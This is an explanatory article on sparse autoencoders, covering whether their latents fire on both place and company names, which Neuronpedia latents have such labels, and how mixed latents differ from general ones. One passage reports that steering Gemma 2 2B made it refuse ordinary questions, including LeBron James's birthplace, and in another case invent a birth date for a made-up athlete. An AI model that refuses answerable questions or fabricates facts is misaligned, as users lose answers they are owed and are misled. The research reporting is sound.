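# Why place names and company names share features in sparse autoencoders

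## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and when does it cover more than one category?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept a person can recognise, but some units respond to several kinds of thing. Place names and company names make a good test case because readers easily tell them apart, yet a unit may fire on both Canada and Toyota. The cause could be a fault in the autoencoder, a property of the language model or a quirk of the names.

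### One token, many directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. Researchers usually assume that every feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that a token's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe the vector at the token "Canada" as a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

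The model's representations of two names can therefore overlap before any autoencoder is applied. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list what a model might be responding to at the token "Socrates" in a syllogism: the word itself, its status as a named entity, its role as a logical variable, its position as the subject of a premise, or its capital letter. "Canada" and "Toyota" share at least the capital letter and the status of a named entity.

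What counts as one feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that cat and car look like two features while "cat+car" looks like a mixture, but they are not confident in any definition. They provisionally define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. The definition leaves open whether "named entity" is one feature or several smaller ones, which matters a lot for interpreting a unit that fires on both places and companies.

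A model appears to have many more features to store than it has numbers per token. It fits them in through superposition, which means using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions holds just n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, others look slightly active too, and this interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

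Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

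Single neurons are poor units of explanation in such a network, because a neuron is one coordinate of the vector and most features are spread across many coordinates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the idea with a neuron that fires on city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. This is close to the pairing of place names and company names, but it is a textbook illustration and not a measurement.

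A neuron can mix features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. They also found a neuron that responded to several non-English languages, and they point out that languages almost never occur together, so their features can share space with little interference. The same reasoning would fit places and companies, since one mention of a name usually refers to one or the other, but this is an inference from languages to names.

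### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo the packing by describing each vector with a larger stock of directions. An encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate copy:

a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ the copy. The list a has one entry for each learned unit, or latent. E is the encoder matrix, with one row per latent, and D is the decoder matrix, with one column per latent. The vector b is an offset that the SAE removes before encoding and restores afterwards, and c raises or lowers the point at which each latent starts to fire. The function σ sets most entries to zero; the simplest choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

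loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. S(a) is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight. Some versions add a term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve "latent" for the unit in the SAE and "feature" for the concept that the unit may or may not capture. Older papers, such as the one by Bricken and colleagues, use "feature" for both, which is why people say "SAE feature" when they mean a latent. Each latent also has two directions, which can differ. Its encoder direction, a row of E, determines when it fires. When it fires, it adds its decoder direction, a column of D, to the copy.

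In an invented example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with all offsets at zero and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. The place latent points along (1, 0), the company latent along (0, 1) and a date latent along (−0.6, −0.8). The vector at "Canada" is (2, 0.3), where the 0.3 is interference and not any real sense of a company. Before σ is applied, the three latents have values of 2, 0.3 and (−0.6 × 2) + (−0.8 × 0.3) = −1.44. The ReLU gives a = (2, 0.3, 0), and the copy is (2, 0.3), which matches the original vector exactly. If S(a) is the sum of the entries and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23.

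The company latent has just fired on a country. Whether that survives training depends on how the penalty counts. Compare the sum of activations (the L1 penalty) with the plain number of active latents (the L0 penalty), both with λ at 0.1:

| Company latent at "Canada" | Squared error | Loss with L1 penalty | Loss with L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires at 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| silent | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

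Under L1, the weak activation adds 0.03 to the penalty and reduces reconstruction error by 0.09, so it stays. Under L0, it adds 0.10 to the penalty, so the total loss is slightly lower if the feature doesn't fire.

Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, three in this example. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on GPT-4. L0, as a property of a trained SAE, is the average number of latents active on a token. Four mechanisms for keeping it low recur in the literature:

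- L1 adds the sum of the activations to the loss, which discourages activity but also shrinks the strengths of latents that ought to fire.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises the number of latents that remain.

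The researcher sets L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but has to search for a λ that gives the desired L0 with L1 and JumpReLU. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary widely between tokens. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) saw one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, so that the result for a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

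### Four situations behind one list of examples

To interpret a latent, researchers usually begin with a list of text snippets on which it fires. A list containing both place names and company names could arise in four quite different ways.

The latent may be mixed, meaning that its direction combines the model's separate features for places and companies. Such a latent would fire on "Lisbon" because Lisbon is a place and on "Siemens" because Siemens is a company, not because of anything the two share. Zhang and Wang give a similar hypothetical example, a latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles. A dictionary with too few latents can produce this kind of mixing, an effect called feature hedging.

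Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, measure how much an SAE's latents mix concepts. For each latent, they take the cosine (a measure of alignment that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones) with the best-matching true concept direction, square it and subtract the result from 1. The average over all latents is the dictionary's polysemanticity. A latent that points along the place direction scores 0. One that points halfway between perpendicular place and company directions has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it scores 0.5. Calculating the score requires knowing the true concepts, which is possible with synthetic data because the experimenter chose them, but no one has a complete list of the true concepts for a real language model.

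A general latent can yield the same snippets without any mixing. It tracks one property that members of both categories have, such as being a proper name, and fires on "Lisbon" and "Siemens" for the same reason. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe an example. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. For each of the four types, they computed how much more often each latent fired on known entities than on unknown ones, then picked the latent whose lowest score across the types was highest. In the 2B model, that latent fired on LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Companies were not among the four types, so a latent that covers both San Francisco and Toyota is plausible but is an extrapolation.

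By the measure of Mencattini and colleagues, a latent that lined up with a true "known entity" direction would score 0 however many types of thing activated it, but only if "known entity" was on the list of concepts. Zhang and Wang openly accept this dependence, and treat a latent as having one meaning only relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. The same latent would be called general if the list included "name", but mixed if the broadest concepts on the list were "place" and "company".

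Some names are ambiguous, such as "Amazon", which is a river and a retailer, and "Santander", which is a Spanish city and a bank. A latent that tracks only companies will have both words in its list, and a reader who skims those words without their sentences will see place names. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes polysemantic units from polysemous words. It tests SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" between the teeth and "space" where astronauts walk. The SAE passes on a pair with different meanings if a different latent activates most strongly for each use of the word. On GPT-2 small, deeper layers generally did better at this,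 which suggests that the model distinguishes the meanings gradually. A latent that fires on both senses of "Amazon" at an early layer might therefore accurately reflect the model's representation at that layer, because the model has not yet separated the two senses.

The last possibility is that a latent fires only weakly on a second category. A place latent may respond strongly to "Ontario" and only just clear its threshold on "Toyota". Bricken and colleagues measured this pattern for a latent that tracks Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When the latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to explain how this can happen. When the feature is absent,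 the pre-activation is low but not always negative, and a ReLU lets any positive value through. A separate threshold can remove these small values. In the worked example above, a threshold of 0.5 sets the company latent to zero on "Canada" and leaves the place latent at its full strength of 2. Weak firings are missing from lists that show only the strongest examples, but appear in lists that sample from all levels of activation.

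### Two meanings of "sharing a direction"

People also say that places and companies "share a direction". This can mean that a single SAE latent fires on both, or that the language model's own directions for the two categories lie close together, and one can be true without the other.

There is good reason to expect the second for related categories in general. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between a broad concept and a narrower one under it, such as mammal and dog. The part that distinguishes the narrower concept is roughly perpendicular to the broad one, and the distinguishing parts of two concepts under the same parent have a cosine of about −0.30, so they point somewhat away from each other. If both narrower concepts stand at the same angle to the parent, these figures imply a cosine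 of roughly 0.37 between them. The measurements come from word pairs in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and not specifically from places and companies, so 0.37 is at best a guide to the cosine between "place" and "company" as two branches of "named entity". Such closeness also doesn't show that the model does anything special with the hierarchy, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) obtains the same pattern from statistics on which words appear together.

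An SAE can have separate latents for places and companies even when the two directions have a cosine of 0.37, and it can also have a single latent that blends two perpendicular directions. But closer directions make it more likely that a latent for one category will fire weakly on the other. For example, if a place latent's encoder direction exactly matches the model's place direction, a company name with strength 2 along the company direction gives it a pre-activation of 2 × 0.37, or about 0.74. The latent will fire on the company name unless its threshold is higher than that.

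## Are there features that fire on both place names and company names?

Some features probably fire on both place names and company names, but there is little public evidence. Two published SAEs each contain a latent whose automatic label covers both places and organisations, and a latent in a third SAE has two labels that together cover companies and a town. A language model generated all of these labels from a sample of each latent's activity. Passages that put cities next to retail chains probably don't come from an SAE, though they look like stronger evidence.

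### Latents whose labels cover both

The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many published SAEs. Each page has a short label, the share of tokens on which the latent fires (its firing density), and the tokens that the latent makes the model most and least likely to produce next.

The clearest candidate is latent 1652 at layer 16 of Llama Scope, a family of SAEs that the OpenMOSS group trained on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini labelled it "names and identifiers related to locations and organizations". It fires on 1.716% of tokens, which is far too often for a latent that tracks only a few particular names.

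| Latent | Model and layer | Width | Firing density | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1652 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32,768 | 1.716% | names and identifiers related to locations and organizations |
| 1649 | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 3,072 | 1.032% | proper nouns related to places, names, and organizations |
| 114610 | Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned), layer 9 | 131,072 | 0.021% | the names of specific companies or brands |
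| 95409 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 9 | 131,072 | 0.010% | geographic names and locations |

A language model writes labels like these by reading tokens paired with a latent's activations and describing the pattern in a phrase. The phrase omits proportions, so a latent that fires on 95 place names for every five organisations could get the same label as one with an even split. The phrase also omits which tokens in a name activate the latent, which could be the name itself or a word such as "County" or "Institute".

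Another problem is that "organizations" is a much wider category than companies. It includes universities, councils, charities and football clubs, many of which have a place in their name. A latent that fired on "Leeds" in both "a train to Leeds" and "the University of Leeds" might well get the same label as latent 1652 without ever firing on a company name.

The lists of promoted tokens offer a partial check on the labels. Neuronpedia works them out from the latent's decoder direction, by calculating which next tokens would gain or lose most if that direction went straight to the model's output. For latent 1649 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Neuronpedia gives these as the ten biggest gains:

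- "Jr", "III" and "Sr", at 1.54, 1.20 and 1.16;
- "berger" and "baum", both at 1.11;
- "oglu", "owski", "iewicz", "QC" and "ovich", at 1.03 or 1.04.

Nine of the ten are endings of surnames or suffixes that follow a person's name. "QC" is also a title that barristers put after their names, although it can stand for Quebec too. So this latent seems to track people at least as much as places or organisations, and "names" is probably the most accurate word in its label.

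"Scotland" is among the ten tokens that latent 1649 suppresses most, but that isn't strong evidence that the latent has little to do with places. The list describes the latent's effect on the next token, not which tokens it fires on. A latent could fire on "Scotland" and still make a second "Scotland" less likely immediately afterwards. The same caution applies to the personal names, but the inference is easier there because "Jr" and "baum" make sense as next tokens mainly when the current token belongs to a person's name.

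The check is almost uninformative for latent 1652, because most of the tokens the latent promotes are punctuation, such as ellipses, quotation marks and a comma, which could follow any kind of name.

The Gemma latent in the table shows how much a label depends on the labeller. Neuronpedia has two labels for it. GPT-4o mini called it "the names of specific companies or brands", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using a different labelling method, listed "Chick-fil-A, Flensburg, Leafs, Buick, Inn". Chick-fil-A is a restaurant chain, Buick is a car brand, Flensburg is a German town, and "Leafs" is presumably the Toronto ice hockey team.

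This latent could mix companies with places, or the first label may be right, if "Flensburg" came from the name of a local business and "Inn" from the name of a hotel chain. The promoted tokens are also ambiguous. They include "Tanger", which is the name of Tangier in several languages and also of an American company that runs outlet malls, along with what look like the endings of "hydrangea" and "honeysuckle".

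This latent is also quite narrow. On average, 121 of the SAE's 131,072 latents are active on each token, so an average latent fires on about 0.092% of tokens. Latent 114610 fires at less than a quarter of that rate. It probably responds to a small subset of company names, and possibly a few places.

Some latents also have place-only labels. One is latent 95409, in the last row of the table, which Neuronpedia lists in another Llama Scope SAE. The token it promotes most is "abad", the ending of Hyderabad and Islamabad. Its SAE has a dictionary four times as wide as the one containing latent 1652, but the two SAEs were also trained on different layers, so comparing these latents can't establish that the extra width separated places from organisations. Latent 95409 fires on just one token in 10,000, so it is very unlikely to cover place names in general, despite its label.

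### Passages with cities and retail chains

Stanford's natural language processing group has published pages that show actual text, not just labels. The pages are part of AxBench, a benchmark that compares how well interpretability methods detect concepts and steer a model's output. The *Concept* page for "proper nouns and specific identifiers" lists nine top passages. One mentions "retail chains such as Woolworths and Coles", another Fort Myers and Orlando, and a third Starbucks and Peet's Coffee. At first sight, these passages show the overlap between place names and company names.

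But eight of the nine passages also introduce their names with "such as" or "like", and the only exception is a sentence about tools from Home Depot. Besides places and companies, the names include baseball players, an interior decorator, a software framework, and the species *Homo sapiens* and *Mus musculus*. Some passages further down the page have the same phrasing but no proper names, including "elements like nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium" and "such as options and futures". The unit may therefore respond to the phrase that introduces an example and not to the names that follow. Stanford NLP does not mark the tokens on which the unit fires, so the passages fit either explanation.

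Two other pages have the same problem. The top passages on Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for "specific entities and locations" include ones about the climate of Seattle, Lord's cricket ground in London, Gold's Gym in Venice Beach and a Shell filling station. The last two contain company names, but both names refer to physical places, so a unit that tracked only locations might also fire on them. Another top passage is an arithmetic problem about toads per acre and contains no names.

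One of the nine top passages on Stanford NLP's *Concept* page for "references to specific places and their characteristics" gives BMW's full name and describes the firm as rooted in Bavaria, so here too the company is mentioned with a place. Another of the nine defines a Python list.

More importantly, these units are probably not SAE latents. An SAE finds its own directions without being given a list of concepts. The AxBench team also built what they call supervised dictionaries. They started with a list of concepts, had a language model write text for each one, and then fit a direction to each concept. The project's code repository, *stanfordnlp/axbench*, offers two pretrained dictionaries of this kind as replacements for SAEs.

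A copy of the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *stanfordnlp/axbench* lists the tool for viewing activations among the resources for these supervised dictionaries. That is good but indirect evidence, because Stanford NLP's concept pages don't list a method, model or layer. Two methods from the benchmark, DiffMean and ReFT-r1, could plausibly have produced the pages, but it is not clear which did. DiffMean takes the average activation on text that contains a concept and subtracts the average on text that does not. ReFT-r1 trains one direction per concept for both detection and steering.

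If the units do come from a supervised dictionary, the mixture of cities and shops is little evidence of how a model or an SAE groups names, because the researchers supplied the broad concept "proper nouns and specific identifiers" in advance. A text generator that had to illustrate that concept would naturally mention cities, shops and celebrities. Some passages read as though the generator worked a concept into an unrelated answer. For example, on the page about places, the reply to a request for five baseball teams opens with the bustling streets of New York.

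The AxBench repository suggests the labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's family of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, as one possible source for a concept list. "Proper nouns and specific identifiers" may therefore have begun as the automatic label of an SAE latent. Even if it did, the passages would illustrate the label rather than the latent's behaviour.

### Broad name latents at four widths

If mixed latents come from dictionaries that are too small, then latents with broad labels ought to become rarer, or at least narrower, as width grows. GPT-2 small offers a convenient place to look, because Joseph Bloom trained a series of SAEs of different widths on the same layer. Neuronpedia has broad proper-noun latents at four of these widths, all with labels by GPT-3.5 Turbo:

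| Width | Latent | Automatic label | Firing density | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1476 | proper nouns related to people, places, and things | 2.629% | rors, gency, lein |
| 3,072 | 1649 | proper nouns related to places, names, and organizations | 1.032% | Jr, III, Sr |
| 12,288 | 9575 | proper nouns of people or places | 1.649% | ospons, itled, pione |
| 24,576 | 1553 | proper nouns and names of people or places | 0.087% | abase, alus, geon |

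Only the label at width 3,072 mentions organisations. Their absence from the other labels is weak evidence that those features don't fire on company names, because "things" at width 1,536 could easily include companies, and a labeller shown mostly people and places might leave out a smaller third group.

The labels are worded about as broadly in the largest dictionary as in the smallest, even though the largest has 16 times as many latents, so they don't support the idea that broad name latents disappear as width increases. But the wording is a poor guide to how broad a latent is. The labels at widths 12,288 and 24,576 are nearly identical, yet Neuronpedia reports that latent 9575 fires on about one token in 61 and latent 1553 on about one in 1,150. The second latent fires about 19 times less often, so it must leave out most of what the first one picks up.

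The promoted tokens also fit the labels poorly. Several that Neuronpedia lists for the smallest dictionary look like the ends of ordinary words, such as "gency" from "agency" or "emergency". At width 12,288, they include "respectively" and fragments that look like parts of "sponsors", "pioneer" and "teaspoon". Only latent 1649 has promoted tokens that clearly suggest one kind of name.

These four latents do not provide a controlled comparison of dictionary widths. They share a layer and a type of label, but without matching their directions across dictionaries, there is no evidence that they are the same latent at different stages of splitting. A dictionary with 24,576 latents also gives far more chances to find one with a broad label than a dictionary with 1,536, so finding one at each width doesn't show how common they are. Measuring the effect of width would require counting such latents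 across whole dictionaries or testing the same set of names at each width.

### An autoencoder trained only on place names

*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) ran a large fixed set of names through an SAE, but all of them were places. The set contained 20,343 towns and other populated places from a gazetteer: 9,959 in Italy, 6,294 in the United Kingdom and 4,090 in four north-eastern US states. The researchers fed each name to Mistral-7B-Instruct with its province, country or state, in the form "Verona, New Jersey". They recorded the activations at three layers and averaged them over the tokens of each prompt.

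The researchers then measured whether each neuron had similar values for neighbouring places. Their statistic, Moran's I, is close to 1 when neighbours have similar values and close to 0 when the values are scattered at random over the map. They counted a neuron as spatially patterned if its Moran's I was at least 0.3 with a p-value below 0.01, and 1,841 neurons, about 15% of those in the three layers, met that standard. Many of them had high values for regions with no obvious connection. One had high values for both New York State and Northern Ireland.

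De Sabbata and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on the middle of the three layers to separate such combinations, and 67 of the latents were spatially patterned. In one of the clearer patterns, a latent had high values across southern Italy and low values everywhere else, even though the prompts named only individual provinces. Another latent had high values for big cities, including New York, London and Milan.

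One latent had high values both in north-east Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-west England, especially around Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues considered whether it might track historic ports and industrial areas, which would make it a general latent. But Genoa has a comparable history and does not have high values, so they described the latent as seemingly polysemantic. This is a better kind of evidence than a label, because they proposed a shared property and then looked for a place that should have it. It is still only one counterexample, and it doesn't rule out some other property that Venice and Liverpool share but Genoa lacks. That property could be spelling, since names in a region often have parts in common.

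The study provides only indirect evidence about features shared by places and companies. Its data contained no company names, so the Venice and Liverpool latent shows mixing only among place names. De Sabbata and colleagues also added the province or country to the prompts because a bare name can be ambiguous, as when "Westminster" stands for the UK government. That makes sense for a study of geography, but it removed the cases where place and company names are most likely to overlap, so the model rarely had to distinguish between a place and an organisation with the same name.

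The SAE was also unusual. De Sabbata and colleagues report that 99.53% of its latents were silent on every place name, which leaves about 154 that fired on at least one. The 67 patterned latents make up about 44% of these, which is more informative than their 0.2% share of the whole dictionary. The TopK limit of 2,048 active latents per prompt did nothing to keep the finished SAE sparse, because only about 154 latents ever fired.

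In practice, this was a dictionary of about 154 latents for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a dictionary that small would probably combine some regions. The mixture of Venice and Liverpool may be due more to this SAE than to Mistral.

Averaging makes the result even harder to compare with the latents on Neuronpedia, which fire on individual tokens. A latent in this study responds to an average of the activations for "Liverpool", the comma and "England", which the model may never produce at any single token. De Sabbata and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and suggest that other choices of activations, dictionary size or sparsity method might give better results.

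### No direct test of the pair

No study found so far runs comparable lists of place names and company names through an SAE, though one may exist. The best available measurement of a single latent across entity types is Ferrando and colleagues' test of the "known entity" latent, which did not include companies. Minegishi and colleagues designed their test for word meanings in general, but its sentence pairs would also suit ambiguous names such as "Amazon".

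That leaves latent 1652 as the best candidate for covering both categories. Judging by its label, it probably fires on some places and some organisations. We do not know how many of those organisations are companies, or whether the latent fires on them as strongly as on places. Even if it fired equally on both, a label could not show whether it was a general latent or a mixture of the two categories.

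## How can a mixed feature be told from a general one?

A latent that fires on several kinds of name may represent one general property rather than a mixture. The clearest example is the known-entity latent found by Ferrando and colleagues, which fires on players, films, cities and songs that the model recognises. They also found an unknown-entity latent that fires on names the model doesn't recognise. The known-entity latent fires on "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity latent fires on the altered titles "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men". Each altered title suggests the same type of thing as the original and has almost the same wording, so neither type nor wording is likely to explain why a different latent fires.

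Ferrando and colleagues took the names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as unknown only if the model got every fact about it wrong, and they dropped names that fell between known and unknown. They recorded the latents at the last token of each name, and excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. They also checked the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents fired more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents fired less often.

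They also tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information, and asked it about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It even made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented a birth date for a made-up athlete. Refusals fell sharply when they instead changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction.

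The same intervention had the same effect on players, cities, films and songs, as we would expect if the latent tracks a single property. However, the steering used about twice the normal activation, so the result shows that the direction can have this effect, but not how much it matters at its usual strength. Ferrando and colleagues also searched every layer for the latent that worked best across all four types, so a typical broad latent may behave much less consistently across types.

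### Names that separate the two explanations

An invented example shows why a list of places and companies can't settle the question. Suppose that a model has perpendicular directions for "place", "company" and "recognised name". "Lisbon" has a strength of 2 along the place direction and 1.4 along the recognised-name direction. "Siemens" has a strength of 2 along the company direction and also 1.4 along the recognised-name direction. A mixed latent points halfway between place and company, and a general latent points along "recognised name". With no offsets or thresholds, they respond as follows:

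| Name | Mixed latent | General latent |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Siemens | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| a town the model has never heard of | 1.4 | 0 |
| LeBron James | 0 | 1.4 |

The two latents behave identically on Lisbon and Siemens. To tell them apart, one needs places and companies that lack the suspected shared property, or other things that have it. Ferrando and colleagues made both kinds of comparison by including unknown cities and known films.

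The right comparison depends on which shared property the latent is suspected of tracking. If that property is being a name, phrases such as "the town" and "the firm" would be a good test, because they refer to a place and a company without naming them. An unfamiliar town's name wouldn't help, since it is still a name. As with the Venice and Liverpool latent, one failed test doesn't rule out every shared property. A latent that doesn't activate on "LeBron James" might still track something that only places and companies share, such as being somewhere a person can work.

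### Examples from the whole activation range

Looking at examples from every level of activation mainly helps to identify a place latent that fires weakly on companies, because company names would cluster near the bottom of its range. A general latent or an evenly balanced mixture would have both categories at every level. An unbalanced mixture is harder to recognise. If the mixed latent in the example pointed mostly towards "place", with a cosine of 0.9, it would fire at 1.8 on Lisbon and about 0.9 on Siemens, so a list of its strongest examples might contain only places.

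Zhang and Wang turned this kind of check into an automatic score called DAME, short for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. A language model first writes an explanation of a latent. For each test question, the researchers pick one text with low activation, one with medium and one with high, using cut-offs based on that latent's own activations. A language model sees the explanation and the three texts, but not the activations, and ranks the texts by expected activation. The latent's score is the share of questions where the whole order is correct. Random guessing would score about 17%.

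Simpler scores measure only whether a latent fires, so they can miss errors about how strongly it fires. Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 synthetic latents by pairing each correct explanation with one that swapped the high and medium cases. DAME ranked the correct explanation higher for all 80, whereas the scores based on firing alone did so for at most 22.

But DAME does not directly distinguish a mixed latent from a general one. The explanation "place names and company names" could accurately describe a mixed latent and score highly. DAME would usefully penalise an explanation that left out companies, but it does not lower the score when describing a latent requires two separate categories.

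The "dominance" in the name is a latent's share of the total activation:

dominance of latent i on a token = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

Here aᵢ is the activation of latent i, and m is the number of latents. In the "Canada" example from the first section, the place latent fired at 2 and the company latent at 0.3, so the place latent had a dominance of 2/2.3, or 87%. Zhang and Wang average this share over many tokens, sort the latents into four groups from most to least dominant, and sample from every group. They therefore use dominance to choose which latents to test and to combine the results, but not to score individual latents.

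Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found that the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs. It varied a lot by type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, but Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because the ones they used had a high L0. They also found lower purity among dominant latents in 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a language model's judgement.

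This matters for place and company names because the candidate latents from the previous section are broad. One of them fires on 1.7% of tokens, so it could well be among the more dominant latents in its dictionary. But a latent can fire often without taking a large share of the activation, and no one has published this latent's dominance. If it is dominant, its label deserves somewhat less trust than the average label, at least in the types of SAE where the gap appeared.

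### Activation distributions for each category

Another approach is to plot how strongly a latent fires on places and, separately, how strongly it fires on companies. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, summarise such plots with a separability score. For k categories, let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of a latent's activations on each one. The score is:

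M = (f₁ + … + fₖ) / k

D = √[ (H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)) / k) / log₂ k ]

M is the average distribution, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The difference inside the brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the latent has the same distribution on every category, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, suppose a latent fires strongly on 80% of places and weakly on the other 20%, and the proportions are reversed for companies. The average distribution is half strong and half weak, with an entropy of 1 bit. The distributions for places and companies each have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so D is √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53.

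Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this score over all the neurons or latents in a layer. They used Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with published SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Their five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. The named-entity dataset had seven classes. These are the results for Gemma:

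| What they measured | Width | L0 | Score on named entities | Scores on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own neurons | – | – | 0.308 | 0.322 to 0.405 |
| SAE | 16k | 116 | 0.581 | 0.431 to 0.650 |
| SAE | 16k | 285 | 0.511 | 0.389 to 0.567 |
| SAE | 65k | 93 | 0.621 | 0.446 to 0.709 |
| SAE | 65k | 197 | 0.537 | 0.407 to 0.644 |

Gemma's neurons separated named entities worse than any other set of categories, and the best SAE scored about twice as high. The DeepSeek results are similar, with 0.325 for the neurons and 0.698 for the SAE. Some of the gain may come from the scoring method, which automatically gives a 1 to any latent that fires on only one category. SAE latents fire much more rarely than neurons, so more of them will get that score.

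Fereidouni and colleagues give one score for all seven classes and don't break it down by entity type. An SAE could separate people from every other type very well, but places from companies badly, and still score 0.621. Their appendix says a figure shows activation distributions for named entities, but the figure's legend lists nouns, adverbs, adjectives and verbs, so it doesn't show how well places and companies are separated either.

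They also measured overlap directly, by selecting the most active latents for each class and calculating the share common to all classes. On named entities, the share was 24% to 34% for Gemma's neurons (depending on the selection cut-off), 4% to 8% for the 16k SAE, and about 1% or less for the 65k SAE. This is good evidence that few of the top latents in the larger SAE respond strongly to every kind of name. But a latent shared only by places and companies would not count as overlap, because the other five classes don't share it.

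A more serious problem with using separability to detect mixtures is that it can score a mixed latent higher than a general one. A known-entity latent that fired equally strongly on cities and companies would score 0, even though it tracks one property. The unbalanced mixture described above, which fires at 1.8 on places and 0.9 on companies, could score close to 1. Fereidouni and colleagues defend this kind of scoring by arguing that a latent with clearly distinct distributions may still count as having a single meaning. That is reasonable if the aim is to read the category off the activation, but less helpful for finding out what the latent represents.

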